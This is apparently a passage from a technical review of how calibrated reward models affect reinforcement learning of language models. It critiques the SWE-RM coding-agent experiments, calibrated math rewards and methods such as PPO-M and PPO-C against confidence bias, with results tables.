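The scores in the first row are perfectly calibrated, but the policy learns nothing from them because it can't make every answer more likely at once. The scores in the second row are the ideal ones minus 0.1, and this shared offset cancels. One of them is negative, so it isn't a real probability, but ECE only measures the distance. For the two updates to be equal, the scores would have to be right for each kind of answer the policy can write, not just on average over answers with the same score.

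Miscalibration can make the updates less noisy, although Shum and colleagues also state that it always makes them noisier. For example, halving a set of calibrated scores makes them miscalibrated but cuts the variance of the updates to a quarter.

Their experiments are suggestive but have a similar weakness. Two judges improved best-of-N by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training was smooth with the first and collapsed with the second. The first had about a third of the second's calibration error, but its AUROC was also higher by 0.095. Both judges were trained on the same amount of data, but the first judge's data had two successes for every failure and came from a mixture of agents and sources, while the second's had four failures for every success and came from a single source.

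In the main experiment, Shum and colleagues trained a coding agent with each of four rewards: software tests, their final judge SWE-RM, the sum of the two, and a poorly calibrated judge. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the agent solved 54.8% of issues when trained with the combined reward and 51.8% when trained with tests alone. The table gives the results, in per cent, on four other benchmarks.

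| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated judge | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The poorly calibrated judge badly harmed the agent's training, but it was also worse at separating successes from failures, and it was trained on 5,000 attempts, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM. A better test of calibration alone would use a strictly increasing curve to convert the same judge's scores into calibrated probabilities, then train the agent again on those. This would lower the calibration error (ECE) without changing how well the scores separate successes from failures (AUROC).

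### Training with calibrated rewards

Agnihotri and Kapoor changed less between runs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on the same mathematics problems with four different rewards. One reward came from their decision model, and another came from the softmax judge built on the same language model. The table shows the ECE for the 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during each run.

| Reward | ECE during training | Accuracy on MATH500 after training |
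|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Softmax judge | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Decision model | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | 76.9% |

The decision model trained the policy about as well as the answer key did, although it never saw the reference answers. Its 1.3-point lead over the softmax judge was not significant (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1 points, p = 0.16). Each reward had only one training run, and just repeating the evaluation of one trained policy changed its accuracy by about a point.

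Even a clear lead for the decision model would not have shown that calibration was responsible, because it also ranked answers better than the softmax judge, with an AUROC of 0.956 against 0.943. When only one of the eight answers in a group was correct, the decision model gave that answer the highest score 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the softmax judge. Comparing policies trained on the decision model's scores before and after Platt scaling would isolate the effect of calibration, but the scaling changed those scores so little that any effect would probably be small.

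In the run on hard problems, where the decision model's probabilities were too high, the policy reached 74.1% on MATH500 after 50 steps, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained with the answer key. This difference was not significant either (p = 0.17), but the policy's accuracy on the training problems over the last ten steps was also lower, at 19.6% compared with 23.0%.

Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the shortfall to overconfidence. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller difference than the answer key's 1 and 0. But part of this was deliberate, because the reward in these runs included up to half a point of partial credit for the steps before the first error. On failed attempts the judge placed the first error about halfway through on average, so even an answer it gave no chance of being correct would typically get about 0.25. Partial credit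 may also be useful. A policy trained on the answer key plus partial credit for failed attempts reached 75.7%, slightly but not significantly better than with the answer key alone.

### Reward models that favour stated confidence

A reward model can also affect how confident the policy says it is. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tested this with pairs of RewardBench answers that were identical except for an added line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2". ArmoRM scored the confident copy higher for 97% of the chosen answers and 87% of the rejected ones. The implicit reward of Tulu-2-DPO-7B was less biased, favoring the confident copy about 59% of the time in both cases.

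This bias was strong enough to reverse rankings. ArmoRM preferred the rejected answer in 8% of the original pairs, but in 59% after high confidence was added to the rejected answer and low confidence to the chosen one. The error would also affect best-of-N, since it changes the order of the scores.

The researchers ran these tests to explain what they had found earlier when they asked policies to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, models trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high numbers, while the models they started from used more of the scale. But ordinary PPO raised the calibration error (ECE) in only 11 of 24 comparisons across two base models, six datasets and two ways of prompting. One reason is that PPO often made the policy more accurate, so high confidence was more often justified.

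The effect was clearer when some training prompts also asked for a confidence score, so the reward model could reward high numbers directly. ECE then rose in 15 of the 24 comparisons. But reward models are probably not the only cause of overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which encourages developers to train models that guess confidently.

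*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* proposes two ways to reduce the overconfidence of models trained with PPO. One of them, PPO-M, adds random confidence scores to copies of answers and fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Before this fine-tuning, the Llama-based reward model preferred the confident copy of a rejected answer 94% of the time. Afterward it did so 38% of the time, and its accuracy on the original pairs barely changed.

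PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence before scoring the answer, then adjusts the score:

reward = r + 2 · (r − m) · (s − 0.5),

where r is the score, m is a running average of past scores and s is the stated confidence, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Full confidence doubles the answer's distance from the average, in either direction, and zero confidence reduces it to nothing.

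The table gives results for Llama3-8B when it reasoned before answering. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions.

| Training | GSM8K: ECE | Accuracy | CommonsenseQA: ECE | Accuracy | TruthfulQA: ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.44 | 54.8% | 0.19 | 71.0% | 0.44 | 41.7% |
| PPO | 0.26 | 73.9% | 0.18 | 73.6% | 0.47 | 41.1% |
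| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.26 | 74.3% | 0.27 | 71.9% | 0.55 | 40.8% |
| PPO-M | 0.19 | 77.0% | 0.16 | 73.5% | 0.43 | 43.7% |
| PPO-C | 0.15 | 76.4% | 0.12 | 71.9% | 0.33 | 46.8% |

Both remedies lowered the ECE on these three datasets without much loss of accuracy, but large calibration errors remained. One reason may be that PPO-C's reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so a policy does best by stating full confidence when it expects an above-average score and no confidence when it expects a below-average one. Unlike RLCR's squared penalty, this reward gives a policy with a 70% chance of being right no incentive to state 70% confidence. PPO-C also compares scores from different prompts with one running average, although Bradley-Terry training does not make scores comparable across prompts.

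PPO-C also did not reliably help the policy tell its right answers from its wrong ones. When Llama3-8B reasoned before answering, the AUROC of its stated confidence was higher after PPO-C than after ordinary PPO on three datasets and lower on the other three. Much of the improvement in ECE therefore came from the policy stating lower confidence overall.

Extending PPO-M's training on confidence scores to DPO worked better on this point. Applied to a DPO-trained Mistral-7B, the extension lowered the ECE on GSM8K from 0.42 to 0.19 and raised the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data improved them less, to 0.35 and 0.60.
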